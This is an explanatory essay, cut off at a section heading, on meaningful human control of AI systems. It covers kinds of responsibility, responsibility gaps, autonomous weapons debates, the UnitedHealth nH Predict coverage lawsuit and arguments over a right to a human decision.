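# Meaningful Human Control of AI Systems, Legal Liability and Moral Responsibility

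## What human control and responsibility mean

Meaningful human control is human control over an AI system that is good enough to make a person rightly answerable for what the system does. Campaigners coined the phrase in debates about autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention), and it has since spread to cars, medicine and public administration. There is disagreement about what counts as good enough. Some hold that a person must make every grave decision. Others think that careful design and deployment can keep a system under control, or that law and institutions can assign responsibility in advance, with nobody present at the individual decision. Skeptics point out that the human overseer often has little real power over the machine but takes the blame when it fails.

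### One decision

An elderly woman is recovering in hospital from a broken hip. Her insurer runs an algorithm that compares her with past patients and recommends ending her cover on day 17. One of the insurer's doctors, who has never met her, looks at the recommendation and signs it. Her family cannot pay for a longer stay, so she goes home, falls on the stairs and breaks the other hip.

A federal court in Minnesota is now examining an arrangement close to the one in this invented patient's case. In a suit filed in November 2023, patients and their families accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of letting a tool called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients,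 then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that the company set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that it disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the prediction. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, says that nH Predict supports care and does not adjudicate claims, and that qualified physicians determine what is medically necessary.

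The suit is best known for a "90% error rate". Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims and let two contract claims go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the insurer's promise that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports the judge's view that these claims depend on whether the company kept that promise when it allegedly used AI. A court therefore has to find out whether the doctors made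 the decisions or only signed them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the plaintiffs on what the company must disclose, according to Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Meanwhile, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is testing AI to preapprove several services, as Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

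### Five kinds of responsibility

Who is responsible for the second broken hip? The question is hard partly because it is several questions.

Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay for a harm, repair it or suffer a penalty for it. Where liability is strict, the injured person need not prove fault, so an insurer could owe damages even if nobody involved did anything wrong. Culpability is narrower. It means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or could have controlled. A doctor who signed two hundred forms in an afternoon without opening a file looks culpable, but one who read the file carefully and relied on a test result that another hospital had entered wrongly probably does not.

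Even the careful doctor still owes the family an explanation. This duty to explain and justify one's decisions to others is called accountability. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm in advance. The doctor had this duty before the patient fell ill, and so did the people who built the tool, bought it or set the staff targets. Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that they must answer for a decision and its results.

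The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart similarly distinguished senses of responsibility through a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reproduces and critically examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role-responsibility). He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible (causal responsibility). Doctors found him sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts held him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life, and he is morally responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility, legal and moral). The storms can be responsible only in the causal sense.

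An algorithm is in nearly the same position as the storms. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to examine which kinds of actor can bear which kinds of responsibility. In the paper, a cause must be a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In the hospital case, the recommendation plausibly passes that test, as do the signature and the stairs. An AI system can also have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties because no legal system treats it as a legal person. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have moral duties either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Companies and public bodies can bear both legal and moral responsibility, although Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately that of the people in it.

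| Kind | What it requires | Who can bear it | How an AI system disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | A law that attaches a duty to the harm; often fault, but not under strict liability | Person, company or state | Many suppliers contribute, so fault and cause are hard to prove |
| Culpability | Intention, knowledge or control, and no good excuse | A person; a company or state through its members | Outcomes are harder to foresee and control, which gives people honest excuses |
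| Accountability | Someone entitled to ask, and someone able to give reasons | Person, company or state | The person who must explain may not know why the system produced its output |
| Active responsibility | A duty to prevent harm, plus the awareness, skill and will to meet it | Person, company or state | People may not see the duty as theirs, or may lack the training or nerve to act on it |
| Felt responsibility | Only the feeling itself | A person | The feeling may fade, or settle on someone with little control |

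Much of the last column follows Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A responsibility gap usually means a harm for which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Whether AI creates such gaps is contested, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have usually considered only culpability. They identify four gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

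Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a culpability gap with a car crash. A driver is using an automated system from one manufacturer, with software from a second company, machine learning from a third, and data from thousands of other drivers. One agency sets the technical standards, another regulates traffic, and another licenses drivers. The car's behaviour may also change as it takes in new data. A crash that somebody ought to have prevented can then leave every party with a legitimate excuse, since none of them could reasonably have predicted it alone. They acknowledge that large bureaucracies had this problem, which political theorists call the problem of many hands, long before machines could learn. They think it matters because people who can reliably escape blame have less reason to take care, victims become less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

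They distinguish moral from public accountability. Moral accountability is the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions when asked, and a doctor loses some of that ability if she relies on a diagnostic system whose workings neither she nor its designers fully understand. Public accountability means that a forum can question officials, pass judgement and impose consequences. Automation may weaken public accountability even when machine learning plays little part. When an agency automates its casework, discretion moves from the official who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Secrecy can also have a commercial cause. In the Minnesota complaint, the plaintiffs say that when patients and doctors asked for their nH Predict reports, staff refused and told them the information was proprietary.

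A gap in active responsibility can arise because people do not recognise an obligation or because they are unable to fulfil it. A technology manager may sincerely believe that her product does the public good and that any harm to users is not her responsibility. A soldier with a new AI weapon may know the law of war well but lack the training to apply it to this system, or the strength to resist a superior who wants the weapon used in a certain way. Boxer similarly distinguishes having a responsibility from being a responsible person. The drunken captain, for example, still had a duty, and could not have behaved irresponsibly without it.

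These kinds of responsibility often fall on different people. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives the example of a new Home Secretary who must answer for failures that happened before she had any duty to prevent them. This political use of "responsibility" is older than its use to mean blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to late eighteenth-century debates about representative government, over whether rulers answered to the people.

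Felt responsibility differs from the other senses because it is a state of mind. The doctor who relied on the false test result may feel responsible for months for a harm that was not her fault. Her colleague with the two hundred forms may feel nothing because the computer had already decided, but he is no less culpable. An insurer can pay damages without feeling responsible, since it has no mind. Porter and colleagues therefore leave this sense out of their four and connect it with the character of people who take their duties to heart. Only experiments can show how much of the feeling remains when people share a decision with a machine.

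### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners describe a person's role in an automated process in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human in the loop approves each action, as the insurer's doctor does. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. A human out of the loop has no role once the system is running, as would be the case if an insurer's software issued denials with no reviewer.

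Defences against incoming missiles and rockets are the standard example of a human on the loop. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had them. An attack may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so people exercise control by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, watching it work, and turning it off if the situation changes.

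The three terms describe a person's position in the process, but they are a poor measure of how much control the person has. A trained crew that supervises a ship's defences, and knows what the system will shoot at and when it goes wrong, may have more control than a reviewer who approves every case in a queue too long to read.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had just told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that assurance with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human, as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be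 "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

Could both statements be true? On a thin enough reading of "human control", yes. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 argued that this alone was clearly not sufficient. Hence the adjective. The organisation asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

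- **Information.** The operator and those who plan the attack need to know about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects will be.
- **Action.** A human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

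An "individual attack" may include several targets, but in Article 36's view, human control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target, context and effects.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before there was agreement on its definition. By May 2014 it was a major theme of government talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Campaigners had meanwhile begun to use the phrase to define the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*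 (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

A more general definition made meaningful human control easier to apply beyond weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing that Roff drafted with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts with control over technology in general and then turns to weapons. It lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability to a certain standard. Little in this list is specific to war. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their examples from driving, diagnosis and welfare offices. They propose meaningful human control as a way to address all four of the gaps they identify,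 by designing whole systems of people and machines to fit the relevant human reasons and capacities.

### The light bulb and the button

Horowitz and Scharre use a thought experiment to show what "meaningful" rules out. A person sits in a room and must press a button that fires a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. This person fires every shot and is fully in the loop, but has no information about the target or the consequences, and so no basis for holding back. Article 36 (2015) likewise insisted that control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

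A person can rely on machines and still be in control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the missile to guide itself after launch. Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as in control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. By the same reasoning, an insurance doctor who signs whenever the software produces a date resembles the person with the button, but she is closer to the pilot if she checks the date against the patient's notes and is prepared to reject it.

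They derive three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

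Horowitz and Scharre distinguish three worries behind the components. Accountability concerns whether anyone will answer for it when a weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. Moral responsibility concerns whether humans still make the moral judgements in war, such as weighing likely civilian deaths against military advantage. Controllability concerns safety, since a weapon that is lawful when it works properly could still be unacceptable if a single failure might lead it to attack many wrong targets. Informed decisions address accountability and moral responsibility, while testing and training address controllability. The distinction is useful because a military could make a commander accountable for every strike and still field a weapon that nobody can stop.

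Proposals differ on how much information a commander needs. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that no army has ever met that standard. Since at least the catapult, soldiers have attacked without a perfect view of the target, using projectiles they could not call back. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's standard of "adequate" information, which they take to mean enough to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful.

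That is a sensible reply to an impossible standard, but present practice will hardly ever fail a definition built this way. Horowitz and Scharre decided at the outset that no acceptable definition could rule out weapons that armies already use without controversy, and then derived their components from present practice. They also don't say whether a person must control the rules of engagement, each attack, or the design of the weapon. So two people can accept all three components and still disagree about whether anyone needs to be there when the weapon fires.

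The three components also don't require that the person be free to disagree with the machine. In the hospital case, the insurer's doctor could read the whole file, understand the tool, and have excellent training, and still face dismissal for departing from the predicted date. The Minnesota plaintiffs say this happened to staff.

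## The case that a human must make the decision

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for this position in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that people confided in it. In the book he distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can do if it has the rules and the data, from choosing, which takes judgment based on values and on having lived a human life. He allowed that a computer might produce judicial or psychiatric decisions, and that some might be correct, but he thought people should not give it such tasks because it would reach its answers on grounds that no human being ought to accept.

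The strong form of the view is that a person must make some decisions even if a machine would make them better. Objecting only to machines' mistakes is a weaker position, since someone who opposes an AI judge only because it is biased has no objection left once engineers remove the bias. On the strong view, a person's presence is also not enough, because an insurance doctor who signs whatever the software recommends has not chosen anything.

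Much official work, however, is only deciding in Weizenbaum's sense, not choosing. A clerk who checks an income against a threshold does not choose any more than a computer would. Those who argue that a human must make the decision therefore have to explain what a person adds, and to which decisions.

### Someone to blame

One argument is that only a person can deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that a person is responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, was free to decide and had alternatives. Matthias thought that with ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes responsibility for the results as long as the machine behaves as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns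 down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to plan its route. The rover then drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never commanded it to. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on data it had gathered on Mars. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its designer has to let it.

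Society must then either give up learning machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with responsibility gaps, a term he coined. He did not conclude that a human must make the decision. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He points out that requiring an expert to check each result would remove the reason for having the program.

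Many of today's AI systems don't learn during use, because their developers freeze the model before release. This narrows the responsibility gap, since developers can at least test the version that people will use. But tests yield error rates, and Matthias denied that such rates settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their optimum, that figure doesn't establish who should answer for the lift that left an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor.

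In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow took the option that Matthias had dismissed, but only for weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has correctly identified them as having surrendered, and attacks perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

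Sparrow argues that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target, but a shell doesn't select its target. The more truly a weapon does so, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the selection. Punishing the machine would make sense, Sparrow argues, only if it could suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of using a machine. He compares autonomous weapons with child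 soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

To justify a ban, Sparrow also needs the premise that nobody may fight by means that typically leave no one responsible for the deaths they cause. He regards this as the least respect an army owes its enemy. He argues that killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The premise is specific to war. It might also apply to prison sentences, but hardly to lift accidents, where compensation is usually enough.

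The best reply is that the weapon doesn't choose at all. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that it only executes rules that people gave it, such as an instruction to fire when a camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95%. On this view, when the weapon kills, the people who set the rules and switched it on have decided to kill. Heller quotes a later article in which Sparrow concedes that one could see the robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. Some philosophers deny on similar grounds that responsibility gaps exist.

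A defender of human decision-making can accept that someone is responsible for the rule and still ask whether anyone decided on the particular death. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a direct link between the intention of whoever starts an attack and its outcome, such as a strike on a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner and time. An officer who releases an autonomous weapon knows only the kind of target, the area and the period. Heller answers that armies have long fought this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range, and infantry fire into areas where they only suspect an enemy. The torpedo is a weak precedent, because a submarine is nearly always a warship, while a vehicle in a city is often civilian. Area fire is a better precedent, and anyone who accepts it needs to explain why a general instruction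 to a machine is worse.

Sparrow's argument also challenges the view that a human in the loop solves the problem. He considers a pilot who makes the final decision to fire but relies on an AI display to tell friend from foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear whether anyone can fairly blame the pilot. Sparrow also expected armies to eventually drop the approval step because combat would become too fast for it and enemies would attack the communication links.

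### What a machine cannot grasp

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that killing by machine would be wrong even if somebody could always be blamed for it. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns writes that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision, even if it is more accurate than humans. He argued that killing a person with respect for their dignity requires someone to appreciate what a human life is and to judge that there is sufficient reason to end this one. In his view, a machine has no such understanding, and the people who wrote its targeting rules in advance never considered this individual. Heyns concluded that a human must make a fresh decision each time, because otherwise the weapon treats its victim as an object.

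The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war and the human right to due process both presuppose that a person judges whether a particular killing is justified. He concluded that people have a duty not to delegate that judgment to a machine.

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, extends the dignity argument to courts, hospitals and insurers. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which roughly means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. When a court imprisons someone for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them and who tells them the result. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and a machine's decision would lack it even if every expert agreed with the decision.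 By her standard, the doctor who signed two hundred forms without opening a file failed those patients much as unreviewed software would have.

Susienka thinks that people who hand over such decisions lose something too, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has applied this idea to war. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), she and Neil Renic compare autonomous weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing, in which procedure and routine weakened moral restraint. They argue that autonomous weapons likewise encourage the devaluing of those targeted and erode the moral agency of those who kill. (Paul Scharre has a similar worry, that nobody would feel uneasy after a killing.) If Schwarz and Renic are right, adding a human to the process doesn't guarantee moral restraint, because working with the machine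 weakens the human's moral agency. But their evidence comes from historical cases of people killing people, so routine may cause this harm with or without a machine.

Heller mainly objects that all such arguments compare the machine with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and fear, and acts on his judgment. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers under fire don't usually reflect on the value of the life they are about to end, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees its victims. By Heller's account, most drone killings are "signature strikes", in which operators attack groups of men who fit a pattern of behaviour, without knowing who the men are. One drone pilot compared killing people to squashing an ant. Heller argues that if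 dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it also rules out most modern warfare.

Heller adds that a person who must approve each shot during a battle works in the conditions that produce the worst judgment, while the people who program and activate a weapon beforehand have time to think. He therefore calls for people to certify weapons in advance instead of controlling them in real time. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) similarly argues that critics of AI in civil decisions mostly base their objections on assumptions about humans instead of evidence about the quality of decisions.

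This is a strong reply to anyone who predicts that humans will behave better, but a weaker one to Heyns. A soldier who kills callously has failed at something he was capable of, and other people can condemn him for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes accusing a computer of wronging someone as almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating their right to life. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues more generally that the appeal to human flaws overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. The comparison with existing warfare can also be a reason to object to existing practices, such as signature strikes, which have drawn heavy criticism for years.

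Defenders can also turn the charge of idealisation against Heller, who compares soldiers as they are with weapons as he expects them to become. As evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. That task is very different from recognising a muddy uniform through smoke. The relevant comparison is between how actual weapons and actual soldiers perform in the same conditions.

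Yet the weapons may do better in that comparison. Heller admits that he can't refute someone who would still reject them, because that person simply thinks dehumanising people is worse than killing some of them by mistake. But the people harmed by this position are the civilians whom a more accurate weapon would have spared. Sparrow himself accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for autonomous weapons, whatever the other objections.

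### The freedom not to apply the rule

People who write rules can't foresee every case, so sooner or later a rule produces an injustice and someone needs to depart from it. Lawyers call this equity. Mercy is when the person with the power to impose a penalty relents, even though the penalty may be deserved. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reports that the British judge Lord Sales has named both in describing public fears of AI in court, along with a lack of democratic accountability. People fear that a machine would apply the law rigidly and disregard pleas for leniency.

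The philosopher Michael Walzer describes how British soldiers at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed that he was exposed. The law allowed them to shoot him, but they talked it over and scared him away instead. Another philosopher, Alex Leveringhaus, argues that armies should keep a human at the point of attack to preserve this freedom not to pull the trigger.

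Heller recounts that the soldiers' sergeant was unhappy because the German could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller thinks such mercy is too rare to decide the issue, citing figures from Vietnam that suggest 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. He also thinks it isn't always good, since a spared soldier may go on to kill others.

Soldiers can also use this freedom to refuse to massacre civilians, which is more important. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whereas human soldiers often obey criminal orders. But whoever controls the software can remove the prohibition. One proposal he cites would require a special "two-key permission" to change the weapon's permanent rules, but a government intent on massacre could probably find two willing people. It is harder to find an army willing to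 massacre civilians, although governments have done so.

Judges who are free to depart from the rules can decide similar cases very differently, and this problem is well documented. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgments "noise". One of their examples is the American asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of criminal sentencing. From 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, and the differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

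Tasioulas answers that departing from a rule isn't noise if there are good reasons for it and judges reliably respond to them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he adds that a bail decision has to take account of the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's children, as well as predict who will flee or reoffend. Such values may have no common scale, so two judges can reach different decisions without either being wrong. This could plausibly explain modest differences, but not a gap between 5% and 88%.

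Mercy also cannot easily support a right to a human decision because, as Huq observes, mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it. A defender of the right can instead claim only a hearing before someone capable of mercy, whether or not they grant it. Heyns thought the worst thing about being killed by a machine was losing even the hope of a reprieve. That hope may be worth something to a man with a rifle pointed at him, but someone under a high-altitude bomber never had it.

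### Reasons from a person

Tasioulas opens his 2024 essay with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves hurries from one patient to the next and prescribes without explanation. The doctor who treats free citizens listens to them, explains the illness, and prescribes nothing until they consent. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the second treats the patient as someone who can weigh reasons.

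The argument from answerability holds that anyone who exercises power over another person's life owes that person reasons. These must be the reasons that actually led to the decision, not a justification composed afterwards, and they must come from someone who could have decided otherwise. A machine can produce text that looks like reasons, but it can't answer for the decision, so a person must make any decision for which reasons are owed.

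The American law professor Eugene Volokh disagrees. He proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by an AI and by human judges. Volokh holds that "what matters is the result, not the process", so if the AI's judgments are at least as persuasive, it may in principle replace the judges.

Tasioulas bases his reply on the purpose of law. Clear, stable rules that officials actually follow let people take the law into account when they plan their lives. The rule of law thereby respects their rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's desires, weigh the reasons and act on one's own judgment. He questions whether a decision-maker without that capacity can fully respect it in others. He thinks that a machine's rulings may *conform* to the law without the machine *complying* with it, since compliance means taking the rules into account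 and being guided by them. *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024) describes his essay as expressing what many judges already feel, that judging means reasoning towards a conclusion rather than back from one.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how easily the reasons for a decision can be written before the human responsible has done any reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and the evidence. It was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. If she doesn't, she revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. She can decide otherwise, but agreeing is less trouble than revising the draft and having the change investigated.

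European law already contains a version of the right that this argument supports. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, also from the Institute for Ethics in AI, finds similar provisions in data conventions of the Council of Europe and the African Union. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a court may not use an algorithm's risk score as the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can safely live in the community.

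Huq is the most thorough critic of the right to a human decision. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq thinks her case is a misleading argument for giving everyone access to such an official, because it includes one corrected error and none of the errors that human review would add. People with bad claims will also appeal. Wealth and education will probably be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim, and the official can't easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made the predictions less accurate. If the tool lacks relevant information, he would rather improve it for everyone than correct cases one at a time.

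Huq is also unconvinced by the appeal to dignity. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may discuss someone's failings in public and then rule in a hurry. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. The legal system is as opaque to most defendants as an algorithm. The wish for a human may also be a habit that the next generation won't share. Since people design every algorithm and choose its data, the issue is *when* a human takes part. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

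Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity. But he wants the law to foster human agency by means other than a person in the loop, rather than leave matters to better machines.

Huq's points about accuracy are hard to answer, but they don't apply to someone who defends human decisions without claiming that humans are more accurate. Tasioulas accepts that a robot judge might be less biased and less noisy, but thinks it would lack the reciprocity of being judged by a fellow citizen, who can be held to account. Huq concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete response to a related claim, that the state's moral authority depends on people's personal participation in legal proceedings. He says only that he doesn't find it compelling. The debate about civil decisions therefore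 ends much as Heller's does, with a premise that people accept or reject.

Huq and Tasioulas also disagree less than they seem to. Huq is writing about decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to train a predictor, such as those on welfare, bail and hiring, and he excludes many matters that now go to trial. Tasioulas's 2024 essay is about appellate judges, so one could accept Huq's view on welfare decisions and Tasioulas's on appeals.

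### Which decisions the arguments reach

Some grave decisions don't require a human. Tasioulas contrasts criminal sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters and patients may not care whether the diagnosis comes from a person or a machine. A diagnosis is a factual claim about the patient, so it doesn't allocate anything or punish anyone, and there is no room in it for mercy. The arguments for a human decision-maker apply again once someone has to decide what to do about the diagnosis.

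The hospital case also involves both a prediction and a decision. A machine may predict better than a doctor how many days a woman with a broken hip will need. But whether to stop paying on day 17 is a decision about what the insurer owes her. She can reasonably ask that a person make it, one who understands what it will mean for her and can explain the decision. Mercy matters less here because she is asking the insurer to keep its promise rather than relent.

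The case for a human decision-maker varies across welfare decisions. Where the law lists exactly which facts count, such as income and household size, the decision requires little judgment, as Huq notes. The claimant still needs reasons, but a clear statement of the rule and the figures may be enough. Where eligibility depends on whether someone would suffer hardship or is fit for work, the case for a human decision-maker is much stronger. Nearly all of the arguments apply to sentencing, because a court condemns the offender as well as depriving him of liberty.

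Some arguments apply only to killing. One is Sparrow's premise about what armies owe their enemies. Another is the claim that honour requires a soldier to risk his own life. Heller rejects this as a demand to waste lives, and it would also make it dishonourable to use drones and snipers. Answerability isn't limited to killing, but in war the dead can't hear reasons, so the duty to give them is owed to their relatives.

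Killing also differs from other decisions because no later remedy can help the person killed. The *Aristotle and AI White Paper* (2024) proposes a qualified right to a human decision, which would forbid machines to make some decisions and allow an opt-out or an appeal for others. An appeal can work for a refused benefit if it is decided before the rent is due. For the woman sent home on day 17, it has to be decided before she reaches the stairs. The target of a missile has no chance to appeal, so if a human decision is required at all, it must come before the strike.

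## The case that control can be built into design and deployment

A group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, thinks that a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody approves its individual actions. In their view, people can exercise control earlier, when they choose the sensors, the training data, the kinds of target and the place of use. Peter Asaro and others, by contrast, want a person to decide shortly before each attack, by which time other people have already made these choices.

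Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) worked out the theory behind this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the philosophy of free will and wanted enough detail for an engineer to know what to build.

### Guidance control

Some philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they had the power to act free of ordinary causes such as upbringing, brain chemistry and circumstance. If only humans have this power, handing a decision to a machine seems to end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists deny that responsibility requires this power. They hold that it depends on what kind of process led to the action, and a machine could be part of the right kind of process.

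John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described that kind of process in 1998 and called it guidance control. It has two conditions. The first is that the process responds to reasons, which means that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street who needs help, know that he ought to go out, and still be unable to. He is excused because his phobia stops him from responding to a reason he accepts.

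The second condition is that the process is the person's own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means seeing that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her because of them. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, but someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter meets it, because she chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

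The coin is already a device outside her head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and treat a whole arrangement of people, software and machines as the process through which someone acts. For this arrangement, they call the condition of responsiveness to reasons "tracking" and the condition of ownership "tracing".

### Tracking

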